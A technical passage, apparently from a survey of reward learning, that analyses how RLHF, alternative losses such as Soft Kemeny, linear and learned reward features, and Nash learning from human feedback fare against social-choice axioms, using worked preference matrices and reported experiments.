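In many preference datasets, a single evaluator labels each comparison. Xiao and colleagues ask why RLHF works well in practice when it violates almost every basic axiom of social choice. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) summarises part of Xiao and colleagues' answer, which is that RLHF satisfies two of the axioms on such datasets. *Pairwise majority consistency* means that if the majorities form a ranking without cycles, the rewards reproduce that ranking. *Condorcet consistency* means that a Condorcet winner gets the top reward.

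The assumption helps because, if each pair carries one vote, every recorded share is 0 or 1. Each label is then already the majority choice among the recorded votes, and the Borda score counts recorded wins. But the fit is consistent only with those votes, which may differ from what most people prefer. With one random vote per pair drawn from the test matrix, D wins 2.39 comparisons on average and A wins 2.07, which are their Borda sums. D beats all four other responses in about one such dataset in ten.

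Single labels are realistic, but the Copeland argument's other assumptions are less so. It also requires votes on all the pairs and a reward that can fit each response separately. A reward model that generalises gives similar scores to similar responses, so it pools the votes from many similar comparisons back into vote shares. Single labels therefore give little protection against D in a model that has learned anything general about what people like.

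### Losses that approximate other voting rules

An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, keep the individual votes and change the loss. Let Δ be the reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. Their two new losses are

Soft Kemeny: σ(−Δ/t)

Soft Copeland: −tanh[β(σ(Δ/t) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ²

where t and β control how sharply the loss changes near Δ = 0.

*Kemeny's rule* picks the ranking that disagrees least often with people's pairwise preferences. It always places the Smith set first. If a response outside the set were ranked directly above a member, swapping the two would reduce the total disagreement, because a majority prefers the member and no other pair would change order. In the test matrix, the ranking A, B, C, D, E disagrees with the average person on 4.24 of the ten pairs, as do the two versions that start the cycle at B or C. The best ranking with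 D on top disagrees on 4.36.

As t goes to zero, the Soft Kemeny loss approaches 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 for a pair in the right order. An and colleagues prove that its minimisers then approach the best ranking the reward model can represent, provided the limiting rewards contain no ties. If the reward is unrestricted, minimising the loss at any temperature leads to the best ranking. This is because σ(Δ/t) gives the vote shares of an imaginary population whose members each add independent random noise to the rewards and rank the responses by the result. The average loss is therefore the average disagreement of a ranking drawn from that population, which can't be lower than the disagreement of the best single ranking. The loss approaches this minimum as the gaps between rewards grow.

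Soft Kemeny has two practical advantages over majority labels. It needs no panels, because individual votes average out to the right shares inside the loss. The swapping argument also works for any mix of comparisons that includes every pair, so oversampling E can't promote D. But Soft Kemeny is difficult to optimise because the loss is flat wherever Δ is far from zero, so a pair that starts far in the wrong order gets almost no correction. An and colleagues make claims only about the minimisers, not about whether training finds them.

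The case for Soft Copeland is weaker. An and colleagues show that for a single pair the best gap is finite and favours the majority's choice, but the same choice is favoured by the Bradley–Terry loss. They then define a soft score for each response and show that it approaches a count of wins minus losses. But a win here means having a higher *learned* reward than another response, so the count restates the model's ranking without tying it to the voters' majorities. When β is large and λ is small, the loss just counts disagreements, so it is Kemeny's rule again. When λ is large, the gaps stay small and the tanh curve is almost straight there, so the loss reduces to the squared loss of IPO and D comes first.

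The experiments in *Differential Voting* fit a separate reward to each of five, seven or nine artificial alternatives and train no language models. An and colleagues report that the Bradley–Terry loss often missed the Condorcet winner when they mixed populations with different tastes, while Soft Kemeny always chose it and Soft Copeland chose it when it was stable.

### Rewards that are linear in fixed features

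So far each response could have any reward. A real reward model computes a list of numbers, or *features*, from the text and derives the reward from those. In the simplest case the reward is a weighted sum, r(y) = θ·x_y, where x_y holds the features of y and θ the weights. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) call the resulting problem *linear social choice* and assume that each person's ranking also comes from some weighted sum of the same features.

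Their main theorem concerns losses ℓ applied to the rejected response's reward minus the preferred one's. It covers every ℓ that takes some value below ℓ(0) and is either strictly convex or both convex and nondecreasing, which includes the logistic, exponential and hinge losses. For any such loss, there are responses and a population for which the fitted reward violates both unanimity and pairwise majority consistency, even when everyone provides a complete ranking. The construction for the logistic loss is as follows.

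1. Take three responses with features a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0). Two thirds of people rank them a, b, c and the rest c, b, a.
2. Fit the weights. The reward of c is always zero, and θ can give a and b any rewards. The best fit spaces the three evenly, at 0.94, 0.47 and 0, which requires θ = (0.47, 0).
3. Add a near-copy of each response. To make a′, b′ and c′, subtract a small ε from the first feature. For c′, also add δε to the second feature, where δ lies between 0 and 1.
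4. Let the majority rank the six a, a′, b, b′, c′, c and the minority c′, c, b′, b, a′, a. Weights of (δ/2, 1) produce the first ranking and (−1, 0) the second. Everyone prefers c′ to c.
5. Fit again. If ε were zero, the copies would coincide with the originals and the best weights would be those of step 2. For small ε they are close to those. The reward of c′ is then about −0.47ε, which is below the reward of c.

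With δ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the fitted weights are about (0.42, 0.09) and c′ scores 0.04 below c. The majority cares mostly about the second feature and the minority dislikes the first, yet the fitted reward mostly favours the first, a preference that nobody in the population has. Ge and colleagues give the majority's weights as (1, 1), which would rank c above c′. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, point out that the proof contains a wrong value and that correcting it restores the result. For other losses, Ge and colleagues adjust δ and the size of the majority.

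The mistake is at the bottom of the ranking, where it would do little harm. But if we reverse everyone's ranking, the fitted weights change sign and the same mistake moves to the top. Everyone now prefers c to c′, and two thirds of people rank c first, but c′ has the highest reward. This means the top-scoring response, c′, is both unanimously and pairwise dominated. Its reward is 0.04 higher than c's, which hardly affects a policy trained with τ = 1 but multiplies the odds of c′ over c by about 44 at τ = 0.01.

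Nasipuri and colleagues report that Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) extended the impossibility to more flexible reward formulas, namely polynomials of bounded degree in the features.

Training on majority labels fixes one of the two failures. Ge and colleagues show that if some θ reproduces the majority ranking, the fit finds that ranking. This is because scaling up that θ drives the loss on every pair towards its lowest value, whereas any other ranking leaves at least one pair with a loss of ℓ(0) or more. The fit can still violate unanimity, as can every linear rule that uses only the directions of the majorities.

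The proof by Ge and colleagues uses nine responses with four features. Eight of them have a single non-zero feature, equal to 1 or −1, and the ninth, c\*, has 1/5 on each feature. Five people each rank one of the four positive responses first and c\* second, and their favourites differ enough that a majority prefers c\* to each other response. But no linear reward can put c\* first. Its reward is a fifth of the sum of the weights, which is less than the absolute value of the largest weight in magnitude, and one of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that absolute value. So the rule must rank some response above c\*. For each response it could be, Ge and colleagues construct five people with the same majorities who all prefer c\* to that response. A rule that uses only majorities gives the same ranking for these five, so it still ranks that response above c\*.

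This example also rules out Smith consistency. Since c\* is the Condorcet winner, it is the only response in the Smith set, yet every linear reward gives its highest value to a pairwise dominated response. This happens because the features of c\* are a weighted average of the other responses' features, and a linear reward can never rank an average strictly above everything it averages. Compromise responses, which many people rank second, may well have such features. If they do, changing the labels or the loss cannot make a linear reward rank them strictly first while the features stay fixed.

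### Two repairs for linear rewards

Ge and colleagues propose a rule called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. It fills the ranking from the top down. Each position goes to the unplaced response with the most majority wins, among those that some linear reward could put there without changing the positions above or contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule satisfies unanimity and pairwise majority consistency. It ranks first any response that a majority ranks first, and its top response stays first if someone ranks that response higher. Members of the Smith set have the most wins, so one of them comes first whenever some linear reward that respects unanimity can rank one first.

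To run the rule, developers need only the unanimous preferences and the majority directions. They must solve many small linear programs, and the number of programs grows with the square of the number of responses. The rule depends heavily on the assumption that everyone's ranking is linear in the features. Without that assumption, there may be no linear reward that respects every unanimous preference, and Nasipuri and colleagues point out that the rule then returns nothing.

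Nasipuri and colleagues instead add a correction s_y to the reward of each response y, so that r(y) = θ·x_y + s_y, and look for the smallest total correction that meets the axioms. Their first linear program requires the preferred response to lead by at least a fixed margin η in every unanimous pair and, if the matrix has no cycles, in every majority pair. A single cycle anywhere therefore removes the requirement for every non-unanimous pair, and a Condorcet winner can lose.

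The second program handles cycles by sorting the responses by their number of defeats, discarding the verdicts that contradict this order and enforcing the rest. Nasipuri and colleagues prove that the corrected reward satisfies unanimity, pairwise majority consistency and Condorcet consistency, for any features and any population of consistent rankings. The corrected reward also places the whole Smith set first, because members of the set have fewer defeats than outsiders, so the program never discards a verdict between a member and an outsider. On the test matrix, the program drops one of the three verdicts in the cycle and ranks D fourth and E fifth.

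The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so developers can score a new response only with the linear part, θ·x_y. A third program adds a penalty for each enforced pair in which the linear part alone falls short of the margin. The penalty improves the deployed reward but can't give it the guarantees. In their basic form, the second and third programs use only majority directions, so the impossibility result for such rules applies to their linear parts.

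Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on data from the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind project in which groups of five people ranked four machine-written statements on a public question. They sampled 500 questions with 2,000 statements in all and used 768 features from a standard text-embedding model, then repeated the test after compressing these to fewer features. The table gives the percentage of enforced pairs that each linear reward put in the wrong order.

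| Features | Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Second program | 1.59 | 0.65 | 1.91 |
| 768 | Third program | 1.39 | 0.44 | 1.72 |
| 768 | Linear Bradley–Terry | 17.51 | 2.24 | 22.71 |
| 500 | Third program | 13.31 | 5.07 | 16.12 |
| 500 | Linear Bradley–Terry | 20.50 | 3.34 | 26.35 |

With 150, 200, 250 and 500 features, the Bradley–Terry fit violates fewer unanimous preferences than the third program does. The program penalises overriding a three-to-two vote as much as overriding a five-to-nothing vote, while the Bradley–Terry loss treats a three-to-two vote as nearly a tie. When the features can't satisfy every pair, each method sacrifices the pairs that carry a low penalty. The percentages describe the pairs used for fitting, so they don't show how well either reward orders new statements. Nasipuri and colleagues also capped the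 Bradley–Terry optimiser at 100 steps, which may account for some of its errors.

### Learned features

Modern reward models learn their features from data, which raises the question of whether richer features would solve the problem. Dong and colleagues study a reward of the form g(φ(y)), where φ is the learned representation and g turns it into a number. They split the reward's excess loss, relative to an ideal predictor that knows every vote share, exactly into two parts. The *embedding loss* measures how much the true shares differ from their averages over pairs with the same representations under φ. The *agreement cost* measures how much those averages differ from the shares that the reward predicts.

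Their example has the same cyclic preferences as the boiler question. If φ gives the first and third responses the same representation, they must get equal rewards, so the model predicts an even split between them when the true split is two to one. If φ gives all three different representations, the cycle remains, and the model's best prediction is an even split for every pair.

Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features reduce the embedding loss but tend to raise the agreement cost, because they reveal cycles that coarser features average out. They prove that a lower bound on the frequency of visible cycles never falls as features are added, though the frequency itself may fall. The split into embedding loss and agreement cost also applies to DPO. In experiments on synthetic data, joke ratings and sushi rankings, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the representation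 grew, and the total excess was often smallest at an intermediate size.

If a finer representation keeps every distinction the coarser one made, and g can be any function, the finer one can reproduce every reward that was available before, so the best attainable loss can't rise. In the three-response example, that loss is the same for both representations, and the whole excess moves from one part to the other. An increase in the total at larger sizes must therefore come from something else, such as imperfect fitting or limits on g.

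A lower loss also doesn't show whether a dominated response gets the highest reward. Suppose the representation can't distinguish D from E in the test matrix, and the reward model is trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss and equal sampling. The lopsided comparison between D and E then has no effect on the rewards. The two share a reward 0.14 below that of A, B and C, so the Smith set ranks first. A richer representation that separates D from E fits the population better but gives D the highest reward. A coarser representation doesn't reliably prevent this, because one that merges D with A gives that pair the highest reward, and training then raises the probability of D as much as that of A.

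## Nash learning with the win rate as payoff

The methods so far all reduce each response to a score, and no set of scores can reproduce a Condorcet cycle. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) work directly with pairwise preferences in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (NLHF). They first train a *preference model*, which takes two responses to the same prompt and estimates the share of people who prefer the first. They then look for a policy that no other policy can beat under that model.

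### A game between two policies

If one policy draws its response y from π and another draws z from π′, the first wins the comparison with probability

P(π ≻ π′) = Σ_y Σ_z π(y) π′(z) P(y≻z)

NLHF seeks the policy with the best win rate against its worst opponent:

max_π min_π′ P(π ≻ π′)

No policy can guarantee itself a win rate above one half, because the opponent may be an exact copy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee one half. By the theorem, we can swap the maximum and the minimum in a game like this without changing its value v. This swap is equivalent to exchanging the two players, which turns every win rate w into 1 − w. So v = 1 − v, and v is one half. When both players use a policy that guarantees one half, neither can gain by changing to another, which is the definition of a *Nash equilibrium*.

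IPO also maximises a win rate, but against a fixed opponent. On the test matrix, with equal sampling and no KL penalty, its best policy always gives D, which does well whenever that opponent produces E. An opponent that adapts to D would produce A, B or C instead of E, and would win 52 per cent of the time.

However, choosing the policy with the best worst-case win rate excludes D only if policies can randomise. Of the five policies that always give the same response, the one that gives D has the best worst case, since it never wins less than 48 per cent of the time. The policy that always gives A wins only 40 per cent of the time against C, and the same is true of B against A and C against B. The solution of the game is a policy that gives A, B and C a third of the time each. It wins exactly half its comparisons with each of those three, 52 per cent with D and 55 per cent with E.

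Munos and colleagues compared fixed and adaptive opponents on a summarisation task, with the large language model PaLM 2 Large as the judge. All the policies started from the same model and were trained with a KL penalty for moving away from it. A policy trained against the starting model beat it 94.3 per cent of the time. A policy trained against its own current version beat the starting model 98.3 per cent of the time and the fixed-opponent policy 78.9 per cent of the time. Training worked best against blends of the current policy and the starting model. A policy trained against a blend with a weight of one eighth on the starting model beat the self-play policy in 59 per cent of comparisons.

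The fixed-opponent policy did worse even against the opponent it had trained on. This could not have happened if training had fully maximised the win rate against that opponent and the judge had agreed with the preference model. The experiment suggests that adaptive opponents make training work better, but it can't show whether they remove dominated responses, since nobody knows the preference matrix for these summaries.

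### Maximal lotteries and their history

Voting theorists already knew this solution as a *maximal lottery*, a distribution over options whose average margin against every other distribution is zero or more. A policy's win rate is one half plus half its average margin, so for one prompt and a finite list of responses, the maximal lotteries are exactly the solutions of the NLHF game. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove this and also allow for people who are indifferent between two responses. If those people choose at random when asked, the recorded shares lead to the same solution.

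Halpern and colleagues trace the idea to Kreweras in 1965 and to Fishburn, who developed it systematically in the 1980s. Others have since rediscovered it, including Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues, who reached it through the study of online learning in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015). In a *dueling bandit* problem, a system repeatedly picks two actions, such as two ways of ordering search results, and receives only the user's preference between them. Most earlier work had assumed that one action beats all the others. Dudík and colleagues drop this assumption and aim for what they call a *von Neumann winner*, a randomised choice that wins at least half its duels against every action.

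According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Wang and colleagues were the first to consider this objective for learning from human feedback. Munos and colleagues then studied a version with a KL penalty, as did Ye and colleagues. In 2024 Swamy and colleagues proposed an algorithm for it, self-play preference optimisation (SPO).

### Computing the solution

To check that a policy wins at least half the time against every opponent, it is enough to check the opponents that always give one response. Any other opponent is a mixture of these, and the win rate against a mixture is an average of the separate win rates. The problem is therefore a *linear program*, in which both the quantity to maximise and the constraints are linear:

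maximise v, subject to Σ_y π(y) P(y≻z) ≥ v for every response z, with all π(y) ≥ 0 and Σ_y π(y) = 1

With n responses there are n probabilities and n inequalities, and standard software solves such problems in polynomial time. We know the best v is ½, so any policy that meets the inequalities with v = ½ is a solution.

The test matrix is small enough to solve by hand. Let a, b, c, d and e be the probabilities of the five responses. In terms of margins, the conditions for doing at least evenly against A, B and C are

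- against A: 0.20c − 0.20b − 0.04d − 0.10e ≥ 0
- against B: 0.20a − 0.20c − 0.04d − 0.10e ≥ 0
- against C: 0.20b − 0.20a − 0.04d − 0.10e ≥ 0

Adding the three lines cancels the terms in a, b and c and leaves −0.12d − 0.30e ≥ 0. Probabilities can't be negative, so d and e must both be zero. The three lines then reduce to c ≥ b, a ≥ c and b ≥ a, so all three are equal. The only solution is therefore one third each for a, b and c.

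A real prompt has too many possible responses for anyone to write down this program, so developers approach the solution by training a policy against opponents derived from itself.

### Why pairwise dominated responses get no probability

In the test matrix, D and E dropped out because each loses to all of A, B and C. Liu and colleagues prove that responses outside the Smith set drop out for every preference matrix without ties. Suppose a solution π gave total probability m > 0 to these responses. There are two cases.

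1. If π also gives some probability to the Smith set, let π_S be the part of π inside the set, rescaled so that its probabilities add up to one. When π_S plays against π, it meets itself with probability 1 − m and wins half of those comparisons. With probability m it meets a response outside the set, and it wins more than half of those, because every member of the Smith set beats every outsider. Overall, π_S wins more than half the time.
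2. If π gives no probability to the Smith set, take any single member of the set. It beats everything that π produces, so it wins more than half the time.

Either way, some opponent beats π, so π is not a solution. Unregularised NLHF is therefore Smith consistent. The proof uses only the fact that every response in the Smith set beats every response outside it, so a majority of 50.1 per cent is enough to exclude a response.

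A policy that chooses only from the Smith set wins more than half the time against every response outside it. The linear program's constraints for those outside responses are therefore redundant, so the whole matrix has the same solutions as the Smith set alone. Removing E from the test matrix doesn't change the solution, whereas removing it under the Bradley–Terry fit moved D from first place to last. In the example with five people and three colours, NLHF chooses blue whether or not green is available.

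With unlimited data, the frequency of E no longer matters either. Munos and colleagues point out that a preference model then learns the true share P(y≻z) for every pair in the data, however often developers sample it. With limited data, sampling still affects which preferences the model estimates well.

Removing a member of the Smith set can change the outcome completely. Without C, A beats every remaining response in the test matrix, and its probability rises from one third to one. This may seem to conflict with a result that Maura-Rivero and colleagues use to recommend maximal lotteries. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no deterministic voting rule combines three modest requirements:

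- *unanimity*
- *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two
- the absence of a dictator

Brandl and Brandt (2020) proved that, if people's preferences over lotteries meet certain conditions, exactly one rule satisfies probabilistic versions of these requirements, and its top choice is the maximal lottery. But independence in their theorem applies to comparisons between lotteries. For example, whether people on average prefer an even mixture of A and B to always getting A depends only on A and B, but which lottery ranks first can still depend on what else is available.

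### Responses that everyone rejects in favour of another

NLHF excludes X′, the misspelt copy of X in the boiler example, if individuals have consistent rankings. Smith consistency alone does not rule it out, because X′ belongs to the Smith set.

Suppose everyone prefers x to y, but a solution π produces y with probability m > 0. Let π⁺ be the same policy, except that it gives x whenever π would have given y. At least as many people prefer x to any third response as prefer y to it, so the change never costs π⁺ anything against a third response. Nor does it lose anything against x itself. Against y, it turns an even contest into a certain win. Since π produces y with probability m, and π⁺ has changed its own response with the same probability,

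P(π⁺ ≻ π) ≥ ½ + m²/2

So π⁺ beats π, which contradicts the assumption that π was a solution. Unanimously dominated responses therefore get no probability. In the boiler example, X, Y and Z each get probability 1/3, and X′ gets 0.

The proof fails if individuals are inconsistent. Imagine that every single person prefers x to y, y to w and w to x. All three responses are then unanimously dominated, yet the solution gives each of them a third. (It also doesn't extend to covered responses in general.)

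A similar argument explains how the solution treats copies. Halpern and colleagues note that exact copies do not affect a maximal lottery, because a response and its duplicate share the probability that the response had alone. By contrast, Dudík and colleagues point out that duplicates can change the winner under both the Borda and the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can affect the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose the list of responses contains only X′, Y and Z, so that X′ gets a third of the probability. Adding the correctly spelt X moves that entire third from X′ to X, although the two texts differ by one letter. The pair's combined share stays at one third, which is probably what a developer would want.

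### When the solution is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, some solution always gives the same response if and only if there is a Condorcet winner. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the whole Smith set, so Smith consistency implies that a solution always gives it. Conversely, if always giving y is a solution, then y has a win rate of at least one half against every other response, so without ties it beats them all. Duersch and colleagues gave an equivalent condition in 2012 for a single-response equilibrium to exist, and Liu and colleagues add that it is the only solution.

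If there is no Condorcet winner, every solution mixes at least three responses. A mixture of two cannot be a solution, because one of the two beats the other, and always giving the stronger one would beat the mixture.

When the Smith set has three members, all of them get some probability. Larger Smith sets can contain responses that get none. Liu and colleagues give an example with four responses, in which each entry is again the share who prefer the row response:

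| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₁ | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| y₂ | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| y₃ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| y₄ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Each response beats the next, and y₄ beats y₁, so all four form a cycle and belong to the Smith set. But the only solution gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ a third each and leaves out y₄, because y₃ beats y₄ and does exactly as well as y₄ against both y₁ and y₂. A policy that produced y₄ could therefore always improve by giving y₃ instead. Against the solution's mixture, y₄ wins four comparisons in nine.

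### Whether the mixture represents the population

Liu et al. and Munos et al. both see these mixtures as an advantage, because a model that varies its answers can preserve minority preferences. Munos et al. give an example with three groups of people and three responses. The first group always prefers y₂ to y₁, the second y₁ to y₃, and the third y₃ to y₂. Each group splits evenly on every other pair. If the groups are equal in size, the Nash solution gives each response a probability of 1/3. If the first group's share is instead 1/3 − ε and the other two have 1/3 + ε/2 each, the solution gives 1/3 + ε/2 to each of y₁ and y₂ and 1/3 − ε to y₃. RLHF without a KL penalty, which follows the Borda rule, switches abruptly from always giving y₂ when ε is slightly negative to always giving y₁ when it is slightly positive.

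The example is evidence that the NLHF solution changes smoothly here, but weaker evidence that it represents people fairly. When the first group shrinks, fewer people prefer y₂ to y₁, yet the probability of y₂ rises. Only y₃ loses probability, and that group has no opinion about it.

In every cycle of three, each response's probability is proportional to the margin in the contest between the other two. If the majority for A over B in the test matrix grew from 60 to 70 per cent, the solution would give C half the probability and A and B a quarter each. A would lose probability because more people preferred it to B. The policy has to include more of C, which beats A, to prevent an opponent from exploiting A's larger win over B. The probabilities keep any opponent from gaining an advantage, but they do not measure how many people want each response. A Condorcet winner gets all the probability,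 even if it wins every contest by only 51 per cent to 49, so the responses that minorities prefer get none.

### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested whether training a language model leads to the maximal lottery. They used the small model Gemma 2 2b and a single prompt that asks for the model's favourite colour from a short list. For each artificial population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and a random person and recording which colour that person prefers. They then trained one copy of the model by RLHF, with a fitted reward model, and another by SPO.

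In each round, SPO samples several responses from the current policy and rewards each one with its average win rate against the others. This reward is a Borda score with the current policy in place of μ, so it changes as the policy does. On the test matrix, the rewards would favour D at first but disfavour it once E had become rare, as in a second round of RLHF. SPO returns the average of the policies from all rounds.

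| Population | Maximal lottery | RLHF result | SPO result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Always blue | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same people, with only red and blue available | Always blue | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three people whose preferences form a cycle | One third each | Always one colour | About one third each |

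In the first population, red is pairwise dominated. RLHF chose it and SPO avoided it, as the theory predicts. In the cyclic population, the three Borda scores are equal, so chance differences in the data or in training determine which colour RLHF chooses. RLHF chose green in the run that Maura-Rivero and colleagues report.

SPO trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the data, and RLHF for 4. This difference probably does not explain RLHF's failure, because its policy was already nearly certain of red, and more training on the same reward would only have made it more certain. The even split in the cyclic case is harder to interpret, because the SPO runs included a bonus for varied output and a tenth of each batch consisted of colours drawn uniformly at random. Both also push a policy towards choosing each colour a third of the time. A cycle with unequal majorities would be a better test,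 since its maximal lottery is uneven.

SPO also did not need a learned preference model, because it took the share of people who preferred one colour to another directly from the data. Each of the three pairs had about 680 comparisons, enough to identify a 60 per cent majority almost every time. With a 52 per cent majority, like that for A over D, the same number would identify the wrong majority about one time in seven. So the experiments confirm that self-play can find the solution when there are three possible answers and the preferences are clear and known. They do not test how well it works with long texts and estimated preferences.

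### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee covers only the exact solution of the game. A policy that always gives D has a worst win rate of 48 per cent, two percentage points below the best possible. Dudík and colleagues call a policy an *ε-approximate* von Neumann winner if it wins at least ½ − ε/2 of the time against every opponent, and for ε = 0.04 the policy that always gives D qualifies. Training that stops slightly short of equilibrium may therefore produce a policy that gives D with any probability. A KL penalty also changes the solution, and in general the penalised policy keeps some probability on every response that the reference policy can produce.

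The solution also depends on the preference model, whose learned preferences may differ from the population's. Suppose the model overstates D's share by three points against each of A, B and C, so that D appears to win each contest with 51 per cent. D then looks like a Condorcet winner, and its probability rises from zero to one. The same error would hardly change D's Borda score. NLHF tolerates some errors, however. If the model overstates D's share by three points only against A, D enters the estimated Smith set but still gets no probability, because it loses on average to an even mixture of A, B and C.

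Even with perfect training and data, Smith consistency excludes little if the Smith set is large. Nothing ensures that the set is small or its members good, although it might be both in an example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, where the request is to summarise the French Revolution and the Smith set is a core of high-quality summaries that a majority prefers to everything else. Liu and colleagues point out that under some random models of majority preferences, the chance that a single cycle includes every response approaches one as the number of responses grows. When a cycle does include every response, none is pairwise dominated, and a policy could produce anything without violating Smith consistency.

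The proofs above concern a single prompt, but Munos and colleagues average the win rate over many prompts. The proofs still apply to each prompt if the policy can choose its responses to each one independently. If the policy were not a solution on one prompt, an opponent could beat it on that prompt, copy it on all the others, and have an average win rate above one half.

A language model, however, uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from one affects its answers to others. Suppose a model has to use the same style, brief or detailed, for two equally common prompts. On the first, 52 per cent of people prefer the brief answer. On the second, 95 per cent prefer the detailed one. The detailed style wins 71.5 per cent of comparisons on average, because the large majority on the second prompt outweighs the small majority on the first. The solution therefore always uses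 the detailed style, which gives the Condorcet loser on the first prompt. Dudík and colleagues define the von Neumann winner for a restricted class of policies in this way, and it guarantees only an average win rate of at least one half against the other policies in the class.

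## Other payoffs in the same game

The win rate is only one payoff for which two policies could compete. Developers might want large majorities to count for more than small ones, or they might rely on a learned preference model that distorts the true shares. Shi and colleagues cover both cases by applying a function Ψ to each share:

max_π min_π′ Σ_y Σ_z π(y) π′(z) Ψ(P(y≻z))

With Ψ(t) = t, this is NLHF. Unlike in ΨPO, the opponent adapts, and Ψ can be any function from [0, 1] to the real numbers, not only a non-decreasing one. Adding a constant to Ψ changes every payoff by the same amount, so it doesn't change the solutions.

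For most choices of Ψ, the two players no longer face the same task, because the second player minimises Ψ(P(y≻z)), which is not equivalent to maximising Ψ(P(z≻y)). Their equilibrium policies can therefore differ, and Shi and colleagues treat the first player's policy as the trained model.

### Three conditions on Ψ

A game is *Condorcet consistent* if, whenever there is a Condorcet winner, the only solution is always to give it. Shi and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when

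Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for every t ≥ ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t < ½

To see that the condition is enough, let c be the Condorcet winner. The first player can always give c, which earns at least Ψ(½) against any opponent. A policy that sometimes gives another response earns less than Ψ(½) against an opponent who always gives c, so it is not a solution.

The condition is weak because it doesn't require Ψ to increase, and Ψ can even be flat above one half. For example, the payoff min(t, ½) penalises losses and treats all wins equally, yet it always selects a Condorcet winner.

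The other two conditions assume that Ψ is continuous at ½, so that a very narrow win or loss earns almost the same as a tie. Given Condorcet consistency, every solution mixes several responses whenever there is no Condorcet winner if and only if

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t < ½

Suppose that always giving y were a solution under this condition, with π′ as the opponent's policy. If the first player copied π′, each pair of responses would occur equally often in both orders, so the first player would earn at least Ψ(½) on average. But some response beats y, and an opponent who always gives that response keeps y's payoff below Ψ(½), a contradiction.

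For Smith consistency, the inequality must become an equality:

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for every t < ½

Every policy then earns exactly Ψ(½) against a copy of itself, and the game is symmetric again. The proof for the win rate carries over, since it needs only this symmetry and the right majority between each member of the Smith set and each outsider. Smith consistency therefore implies both of the other properties. (It doesn't let developers choose the mixture: Shi and colleagues also prove that no smooth Ψ can make the solution match a given target distribution in general.)

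| Payoff Ψ(t) | Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) compared with 2Ψ(½) | Always selects a Condorcet winner | Always mixes without one | Smith consistent | Solution on the test matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | equal | yes | yes | yes | A, B, C, a third each |
| log(t/(1−t)) | equal | yes | yes | yes | A, B, C, a third each |
| t² | at least as large | yes | yes | no | A, B, C, a third each |
| min(t, ½) | at most as large | yes | no | no | always D |

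The last row shows what can happen when the sum is too small. Against an even mixture of A, B and C, each of the three earns (0.50 + 0.50 + 0.40)/3 = 0.467, because the payoff counts a 60 per cent win rate as only 0.50 but a 40 per cent win rate as 0.40. D loses to all three, but its win rate against each is 48 per cent, so it earns 0.48. Always giving D guarantees 0.48, and no other policy earns as much against that mixture. The solution would still be always to give D if E were removed, even though D would then be the Condorcet loser.

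### A squared payoff that keeps a dominated cycle

The payoff t² fails for the opposite reason. It rewards a large win more than it penalises an equally large loss, so it favours lopsided contests. The majorities in the test matrix's cycle are too small for this to matter, but the failure appears in a cycle with larger majorities.

In one example, six responses form two cycles of three. Within each cycle, every response beats the next with 90 per cent of the vote. Every member of the first cycle beats every member of the second with 52 per cent. The first cycle is the Smith set, so all three members of the second are pairwise dominated.

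By symmetry, we can let each player choose a cycle and then pick one of its members uniformly at random. When both choose the same cycle, the first player earns (0.90² + 0.50² + 0.10²)/3 = 0.3567 on average. When they choose different cycles, the first player earns 0.52² = 0.2704 or 0.48² = 0.2304.

| First player's choice | Opponent in the first cycle | Opponent in the second cycle |
|---|---|---|
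| First cycle | 0.3567 | 0.2704 |
| Second cycle | 0.2304 | 0.3567 |

The first player does best by matching the opponent's cycle, and the opponent does best by avoiding a match. Neither can settle on one cycle. Let m be the probability that the first player chooses the second cycle. The best m makes the opponent's two options equally good:

0.3567(1 − m) + 0.2304m = 0.2704(1 − m) + 0.3567m

This gives m = 0.0863/0.2125, or about 40.6 per cent. The trained model would give a pairwise dominated response two times in five.

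No population of people with consistent rankings could produce those cycles, because the shares around each one sum to 2.7, above the limit of 2. But the failure also occurs with consistent rankings. Suppose that 51 per cent of people rank all of the first cycle above all of the second, the rest do the reverse, and the majorities inside each cycle are two to one, as in the boiler example. The same calculation puts about 23 per cent on the dominated cycle.

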